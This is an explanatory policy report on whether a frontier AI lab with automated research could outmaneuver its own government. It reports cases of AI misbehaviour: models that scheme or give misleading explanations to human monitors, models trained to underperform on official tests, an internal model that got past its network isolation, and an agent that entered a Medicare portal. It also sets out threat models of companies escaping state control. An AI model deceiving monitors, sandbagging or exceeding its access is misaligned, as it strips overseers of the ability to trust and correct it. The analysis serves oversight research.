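# Whether a frontier AI company with automated research could outmaneuver its own government

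## What is being asked, and how far AI research is automated today

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Several of these labs want AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI systems. Some writers on AI policy argue that a company that succeeded could gain such a lead in strategy, law, persuasion and technology that its own government could no longer govern it. Others answer that the government would still control the police, the courts and the electricity supply, and could stop any firm on its territory.

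The question is whether a US company whose AI systems do most of its research could get its way in a dispute with the government, by what means, and for how long. In this scenario, only the company's own staff can use its best models. The government wants something the company does not, such as an inspection of those models, a halt to a training run, or a military use the company has refused.

In this report, the host government is the government of the country where a lab has its staff, assets and legal seat, mostly the United States. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and judging the experiments that produce better AI systems. This research uses compute, the chips and machine time that labs need to train and run their models. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Internal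 deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) define AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as automating most of a lab's research and engineering once the lab would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

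### Four degrees of outmaneuvering

A company could get the better of its government in a small way or a very large one. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. Escaping scrutiny for a time. A lab trains a model that can break into well-defended networks and uses it internally for half a year. Officials learn of it when the company announces a product.
2. Getting the rules the company wants. A bill would require outside audits. After a campaign that the lab's AI helped to plan, the legislature passes a version under which the lab audits itself.
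3. Becoming too costly to overrule. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces run on the lab's models, so an order to switch them off would do the government more harm than the company's disobedience does.
4. Defeating the state. Officers try to enforce an order and fail, because the company can disable the communications, money or weapons that enforcement depends on.

The answer can differ by the degree of outmaneuvering. Ordinary companies delay disclosures and win favourable rules without advanced AI, so for the two lower degrees the question is how much AI would add. It is much more doubtful that a company could defeat the state, and evidence that a lab can keep a secret for six months does little to settle that. The degrees are still connected, because a lab that escapes scrutiny for a year could use that time to make itself hard to overrule.

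### The company and the government

"The company" here means an executive team acting with AI systems that do what the team wants. A model that pursued its own aims would pose a different problem, one in which the company might need the government's help. The rest of the staff may not go along with executives who want to defy the government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, or deliberately controlling its speed.

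The government also consists of several actors, including the executive, legislature, courts, agencies and armed forces, and they can disagree. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two episodes from June 2026 that show how sharply they can differ. According to press reports, Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, to work on offensive cyber operations. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, on national security grounds that it did not define.

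The company may also want more regulation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. In a contest between a lab and the government, part of the government may therefore be on the lab's side.

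### How much of the work AI systems do

The scenario assumes a lab whose AI does most of the research. No lab has reported reaching that point, though two have published figures on how close they are.

Anthropic released its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5. About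 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic got these numbers by rating tasks it found in its internal work records, including Slack messages. The company was assessing its own work, using records that outsiders cannot see. The jump from under 1% to 26% is large enough that some rise very probably took place, but the exact level is less certain.

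Eleven days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". This system, with people directing it, completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

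OpenAI reports that until June 2026 its agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts "preliminary".

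*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes three phases of automation, based on interviews with 25 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three universities. In the first, AI is a tool that speeds up human researchers. In the second, it is a collaborator that makes design decisions and poses research problems while humans guide the larger goals. In the third, full automation, AI systems run complete research cycles, and the results improve when humans stop overseeing them. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be somewhere between the first and second phases. A lab at that stage still depends on human researchers, who could object, resign or tell outsiders if it tried to outmaneuver its government.

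### How much faster the models improve

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at 0.26, and *s* so large that those tasks take no time, the research goes only about 1.35 times as fast. The tasks that AI cannot do come to limit the overall speed, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own report. The 1.35 figure is not an estimate of Anthropic's real speed-up, because Anthropic's 26% may not be a share of time and AI also helps with much of the other work.

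The same reasoning explains why employees' estimates are so much higher than others. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would only double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, examined an earlier report of a fourfold gain and gave a low-confidence best guess that AI sped up the staff's labour about 1.55 times.

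Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with that model in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times but did not claim a doubling.

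The only detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and saw data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

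Several things weaken the estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmark scores are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. And Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He conceded that the redactions make METR's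 work harder to check.

METR's reading of the August report is easier to assess because it concerns a claim Anthropic made in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

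The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the doubling threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned stock market listing to say that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the card covers one model, while the company based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement carries some legal weight because it appears in a prospectus, but it is a forecast by the company about itself.

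Researchers disagree about whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Sixteen of Field's 25 interviewees expressed doubt at some point that improvements in AI research would compound. IFP acknowledges that even full automation might only sustain the current trend. It also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation by 2028.

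A government that tried to follow all this from public data would have seen little of it. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. METR's higher figure includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on research automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data are benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much labs automate. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

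The gap between internal and public models may well widen, since faster research inside a lab can extend its lead over everyone outside. Of the 20 researchers who told Field what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release. Most thought companies would mainly use such models themselves. Field suggests this is because a model that speeds up AI research enough may be worth more to its maker in the lab than on the market.

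## How a research lead could turn into power over a government

The argument that a lab could grow too strong for its government to control has five steps:

1. AI systems that do research speed up AI progress.
2. Faster progress turns a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability.
3. The leading company keeps its best systems to itself.
4. Those systems outperform the government's people in strategy, law, persuasion and cyber operations.
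5. The government can no longer check the company.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the uncertainty compounds. If each of the first four steps had a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all four would be about 24%. A company might still escape scrutiny for a time, or win the rules it wants, without completing every step.

### Who made the argument

A lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought a single project was more likely to gain one if AI went quickly from human level to far beyond it, because rivals would have little time to catch up. He also expected governments to watch for this, and thought a state would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close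 to such a leap. A private company would then make the leap only if its government noticed too late or chose not to act.

Later writers mostly applied the idea to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, the first actor to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close, then uses it to build weapons that nobody can resist. The paper contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without allowing any one actor to prevail over the rest.

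Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines threats from inside a country. One of their main worries is that a few people could have exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities. They expect fewer companies to stay at the frontier, because training costs are rising and the first company to automate its research may pull away. They also expect access to narrow inside the leading company, where executives may restrict dangerous capabilities while demanding unrestricted use for themselves, and AI systems may replace the human researchers who now need the strongest models to do their jobs.

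Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argued most directly in 2026 that a company could gain power over a government this way. She argues that defenders need tools that match the attackers' tools. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and software developers already need AI to fix security holes as fast as other AI systems can find them. If one company's AI became far stronger than everything else, no other system could defend against it, and the police and the armed forces would have to rely on that company for protection from its own AI.

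### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra's argument depends on the difference between a lead in time and a lead in capability. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another when its AI begins to speed up its research. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader will have made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress instead of three if its research is five times as fast, and 30 months' worth if it is ten times as fast.

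Past models give a rough idea of how much that is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) came out 15 months apart and differ by about 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of overall language-model capability. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight months apart and differ by less than nine points.

What happens next depends on whether the leader's speed holds steady, keeps rising or falls back. The table shows the gap between the labs, in months of ordinary progress, if the follower repeats the leader's path three months later.

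| How the leader's speed develops | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times normal throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Five times normal, doubling every three months | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Ten times normal for six months, then progress stops at a limit | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the leader's research runs at a steady ten times normal speed, its lead over the follower grows during the first three months and then stays the same. The lead keeps growing, as the dominance doctrine predicts, only if the leader's speed keeps rising. If progress runs into a limit, the follower catches up.

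The follower can also reduce the gap by getting equally good research AI sooner. If it did so after one month instead of three, and then ran at ten times normal speed as well, it would stay 12 months behind instead of 30.

How far the government falls behind a lab depends on which models officials can use. If a lab running at ten times normal speed withheld each new model for six months, officials would be using AI five years of ordinary progress behind the lab's. A second lab at the same level would help them only if it let them use its best models. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead would equal six months of ordinary progress.

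### Whether the research can keep speeding itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI research would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms. But each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

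The paper's condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three quantities, multiplied together, come to more than one:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them each roughly tripled every year. For the third they use about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. The second quantity then has to be more than about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. At that rate, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, which is enough to double efficiency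 again.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At 9%, a doubling of efficiency produces only a little over half of the next doubling, so the effect fades. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The same calculation with Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold gain gives less than 3%.

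But a 15-month average can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is going up. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's nine economists, who also work at METR, called the calculation "very loose" in a July note on the project for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

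In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth became explosive within six years when software research was fully automated and other research sectors were 5% automated. This is compatible with the 9% estimate, because that estimate describes the loop as it works now, when no lab has fully automated its research.

A lab could also be moving fast without having crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and the change to self-amplifying progress need not come at any particular level of capability. If that is right, METR's finding of a doubled pace does not show whether Anthropic is near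 the threshold. A government that tested only the models' capabilities could miss the change.

Sceptics expect friction to limit the gains from automated research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to their own development, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential because waste and repetition will grow as labs add agents and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe a middle case, a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up some parts of model training until they reach a ceiling. Software that already runs at 50% efficiency, for example, can get at most twice as fast. Better algorithms may also bring little benefit until a lab has enough chips to train larger models with them.

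A spurt corresponds to the last row of the table, where the follower catches up. Even a temporary lead could matter in a dispute with a government. If the dispute lasted six months, a company would gain from a lead that disappeared in the ninth month.

### How close the rivals are

So far no company has stayed far ahead for long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year before that. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

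These figures are for individual models, and a company can replace its own model at the top, so its lead can last much longer than seven weeks. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April each scored higher than the Anthropic and Google models listed up to that date. The leads were small, though. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 in June. Epoch's margin of error for each score is several points, so the two are practically level.

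Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to run, so a government can run one on its own machines and no company can cut off its access. That gives officials a minimum level of AI capability however a dispute with a lab turns out.

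All this evidence leaves out unreleased models and comes from a period when people still did much of the research. Cotra accepts that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another, but she argues that the same lead would amount to much more progress once research is automated. If both labs ran at ten times normal speed, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of ordinary progress, and the four-month lag of open models would equal 40 months.

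Today's close race is therefore weak evidence about how a period of very fast research would go, although it suggests that the leader would start with a short lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improves gradually, other states can build their own systems and stay roughly level, so a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid leap. The same reasoning applies to companies, and there is little evidence for such a leap so far.

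The leading company may face fewer rivals in future, even without a leap. Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier has lower costs than several smaller ones, because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to buy more chips or lobby for restrictions on its competitors.

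### Whether the leader would keep its best systems to itself

Labs already use models internally for months before releasing them. Field suggests a commercial reason for holding models back, and Forethought adds that safety and security concerns could lengthen the delays. A company could then withhold a model for safety reasons that regulators might accept and still gain a private advantage.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks for a lab. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that labs have strong incentives to see their systems adopted across the economy, and that relying on internal use instead is harder than supporters of the argument suppose. In the economic feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, sales pay for more chips, and the chips produce better models. Even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow that loop. Investors also provide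 much of the labs' money, and a company that released nothing would have trouble convincing them of its progress.

A lab can avoid much of this cost by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one. The commercial objection is therefore strong against a lab that withholds everything, but much weaker against one whose internal model is a few months ahead of its products. If research ran at ten times normal speed, a lead of a few months would be enough for the argument to hold. Whether a lab could also hide the stronger model's existence is a separate question.

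Forethought warns that heads of state and military leaders could also demand access to a company's AI on national security grounds, and Anthropic has reportedly already placed engineers with the National Security Agency. Access shared only with part of the executive branch would not give the company an advantage over that part, but it could leave Congress, the courts and the public worse informed than both.

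Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside party would have to check compliance with both rules. She also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but notes that a tighter race leaves each less time for safety work.

The rule on sales would limit the gap with the government, but it would also put the strongest hacking capabilities on the open market. Forethought recommends that the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, go first to those defending critical systems. For strategy and political skill, it prefers public release. If a company doesn't release these capabilities, it should give auditors, its board and members of several parties in government the same access as its executives.

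### Which skills would come first

Supporters of the argument point to the number of AI workers a company could run as well as their ability. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent AI. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that the AI needs no more computation than the human brain to do the same thinking. If it needed 100 times as much, the same chips would run 10 to 100 million copies, still far more than the number of people any agency could assign to watch one company. But the company would also need chips for experiments, which would leave fewer to run copies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

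Billions of AI workers would be better at some tasks than others, because AI improves fastest where it can check its own results quickly, as in programming, games and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these "narrow" capabilities in the near term than in the "broad" ones that matter across the economy. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also expect the biggest gains in fields that can advance through reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

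The skills a company would need against its government differ in how quickly and clearly their results can be judged. An attempt to break into a computer works or fails within seconds, so cyber skills should improve early. A legal argument can take years to reach a final ruling. A lobbyist may never learn which conversation changed a senator's vote, and a new political strategy is hard to test without trying it in public. A lab's first large advantage over the state would therefore probably be in hacking, though the state has specialist agencies there too. Its advantage in politics might come much later or stay small.

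Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how far AI will surpass people in political campaigning, deal-making and strategy. But progress in narrow skills could carry over to these areas. For instance, a system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help in politics and law.

### From skill to authority

Even a system that surpassed every human expert in law, strategy and persuasion would lack three things that governments have.

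Power over a government also depends on authority, resources and obedience, which a research lead does not automatically provide. An AI that knew more law than every judge in the country could not issue a ruling, and a court would still have to accept even its best appeal against an inspection. The company also depends largely on other people for the chips, electricity and money its models need. Police officers carry out a court order because it comes from a court, even when the losing side's lawyers had the better argument.

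The usual argument is that a company could use its skill to acquire the resources and influence it lacks. Forethought expects advanced AI to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, which would pay for chips and staff. The company could also persuade officials to support it. If the police and the army came to depend on its AI for defence, as Cotra fears, it would hardly need formal authority, because ministers would hesitate to give the company orders it disliked.

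Forethought's more fundamental reply is that even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to obey them, and any of these people can refuse. Machines that did these people's jobs and followed one person's instructions would remove that check. For example, a strike by people whose work AI already does would achieve little.

This reply holds only if AI has been put in the jobs of soldiers and officials, whose obedience it would replace, and the state decides whether that happens. A lab whose AI worked only in its own data centres would have an obedient workforce, but the police would still answer to the government. To gain power over the government, the company would need the state to buy its systems on a large scale, or it would need weapons and secret loyalties of the kinds Forethought describes.

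The other replies take time. A company has to earn money, win allies and sign contracts before it can use them against a government, and other people can see much of this happening. But fast research may leave the government little time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster, with the Cuban Missile Crisis over in 31 hours. For decision-makers, they write, this would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Government procedures also impose some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance.

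The company would face some of the same delays in turning skill into power, because customers, legislators and builders also work at human speed. The state has an advantage because it can step in before this process is complete. Katzke and Futerman argue that if states can see early on that a project will lead to a decisive advantage, they can use coercion or force to stop it. Their argument concerns foreign governments, but the lab's own government is much better placed to do this, since the staff and buildings are on its territory.

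## Keeping capabilities hidden from the government

A government can stop a company from turning a research lead into power only if officials know about the lead. The company could try to hide that a model exists, what it can do, and how fast the company is improving its models.

Outsiders usually learn that a model exists when the company releases it, or shortly before if the company or its staff talk. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model so it could strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Outsiders knew about the delay because Anthropic chose to announce it.

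A model's abilities are easier to hide than its existence. When a company releases a model, it normally publishes a system card with its own test results, and independent testers publish theirs over the following weeks. Until then, outsiders see only the results the company selects. Someone could also train a model to do worse in official tests than in the lab's own work.

The pace of progress is the hardest of the three to see, because a lab can speed up for months without releasing anything. An outsider would have to compare successive models, including the unreleased ones. IFP wants labs to publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones on benchmarks, how they divide computing power between tasks, and how often people review the AI's work. No law requires them to disclose most of this. A lab may also be unsure of its own pace, as Anthropic was about its doubling threshold.

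### Models that never leave the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, examines internal deployment as a problem for governments as well as companies. An internal system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. A few people may have special access to it, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

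Stix and colleagues examined the danger that a lab might unknowingly assign its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues its own goals, and the danger that a company might gather economic and political power without outsiders noticing. They expected companies to keep a growing number of the most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems were in use.

There are signs that labs are now considering this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people about the risks of models that the two companies had not released. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the companies were discussing whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or open them only for certain purposes, such as scientific research. Neither has announced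 such a decision, and the account relies on unnamed sources.

A model can also cause trouble long before its release. OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model got past its network isolation. A government that first examined a model at release would have missed the incident.

Stix and colleagues recommend that a company write a system card before using a model internally and share the card with the relevant government agencies. They also want companies and governments to plan together for emergencies. In return, a government could offer a company access to energy and better security. They address these recommendations to companies, though, and a company that wanted to hide a model would have little reason to follow them.

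### How officials could find out

Frontier AI needs chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department track sales of US chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. These methods would still work if AI replaced a lab's staff, since running more agents takes more computing power.

Officials can learn how much computing power a lab has from its chips and electricity use, but they learn much less about what the lab achieves with it. An official who tracked only these would probably have missed the doubled pace at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to extra training compute.

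A cloud company that rents machines to a lab knows how much computing the lab buys and when. Investors hear about future models when the lab asks them for money. Both would have this information however few people the lab employed, but both have commercial reasons to keep the lab's secrets. If the lab is listed on a stock market, the public learns some of what investors know. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its doubling threshold.

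Staff can reveal far more than any of these sources, because they may know about all three things a lab might hide. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says several of Mills's sources described models that concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, behavior that an electricity bill would not reveal.

Of the ways a government could learn about a hidden model, whistleblowing weakens most when AI replaces staff. Forethought warns that AI systems could develop weapons without any human workers who might report it, and the same applies to concealing a model. Today many people work on each major release, and any of them can tell a colleague, a journalist or a regulator. If AI systems ran the experiments and wrote the logs and incident reports, a handful of executives might be the only people who knew. An AI system could in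 principle report wrongdoing too, but the company that trains it has a lot of influence over whether it would.

Congress can subpoena documents and the employees who remain, but a committee has to know roughly what to ask for. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and their plans for the new Congress include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

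Government testing doesn't depend on the lab's staff in the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main US body for this work. If officials test models only just before release, they may never see a model that the company keeps for itself. IFP proposes placing CAISI staff inside the labs, where they could learn about major research projects and internal deployments.

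Outside evaluators embedded in a lab, with continuing access to its models and records, could solve the timing problem. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a temporary version of this. But METR relied partly on interviews with employees, and a highly automated lab would have fewer people to interview. Evaluators would depend more on records, which the lab's own AI systems might have written.

The terms of access also matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. An evaluator who can see everything but tell the government little would not help officials much. To be useful to them, the evaluator would need permission to report directly to an agency, under an arrangement the company could not end if it disliked the findings.

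Intelligence agencies could learn a lot from a lab that works with them, as Anthropic reportedly does with the National Security Agency. They are less free to spy on a US company that doesn't cooperate, because US law restricts domestic surveillance. In line with these limits, IFP proposes that the agencies collect intelligence on Chinese labs and help American ones protect themselves against espionage.

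A US lab would have trouble hiding a very large training run from a government that was looking for it. It could much more easily hide what the resulting model can do, and could probably hide faster research for months. That is enough for a company to escape scrutiny for a time. Secrecy alone would not make the company hard to overrule, because no outside customers depend on a hidden model.

### Concealment, delay and ignorance

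The known gaps between what labs had and what outsiders could see have different causes. In some cases, the company announced a model but restricted its use. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose release IFP describes as a significant jump in the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google did the same on 30 September with its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the general public for the time being. Officials knew that both models existed and could ask for access.

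Labs have also shown what a model produced without releasing the model, deciding for themselves what to show and when. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an unreleased research version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians could check the proofs but not test the models, and the proofs gave officials little idea of how good either model was at hacking or persuasion.

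In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, so for at least a month no disclosure rule could have made it report the entry. It reported the entry on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay, but a 15-day deadline would have done so only if OpenAI had learned of the entry before the last week of August.

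None of these cases, as reported, shows a lab lying to its government about a model. Anthropic's August risk report is closer to concealment, because the public version was worded with more certainty than the private one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. But readers of the public version could still learn that AI was speeding up the work.

Officials will often be unable to tell from outside whether a company deliberately concealed an incident, delayed reporting it, or didn't know about it. A company that discloses an incident late can say it only just found out, and the evidence that could confirm or refute this is in its own logs. The reason for a late disclosure still affects what a government should do, because penalties can deter concealment and deadlines can limit delay, but a company that didn't know needs better monitoring inside the lab.

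### What labs have to disclose

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI companies had no duty to disclose information about their internal models. Three US states have since passed laws that require at least some disclosure.

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Before deploying a new model, these developers must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company needs no such report.

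The law also requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

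New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. The table draws on SB 53 and two summaries by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
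| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Staff who manage safety risks | None | Staff who manage safety risks |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

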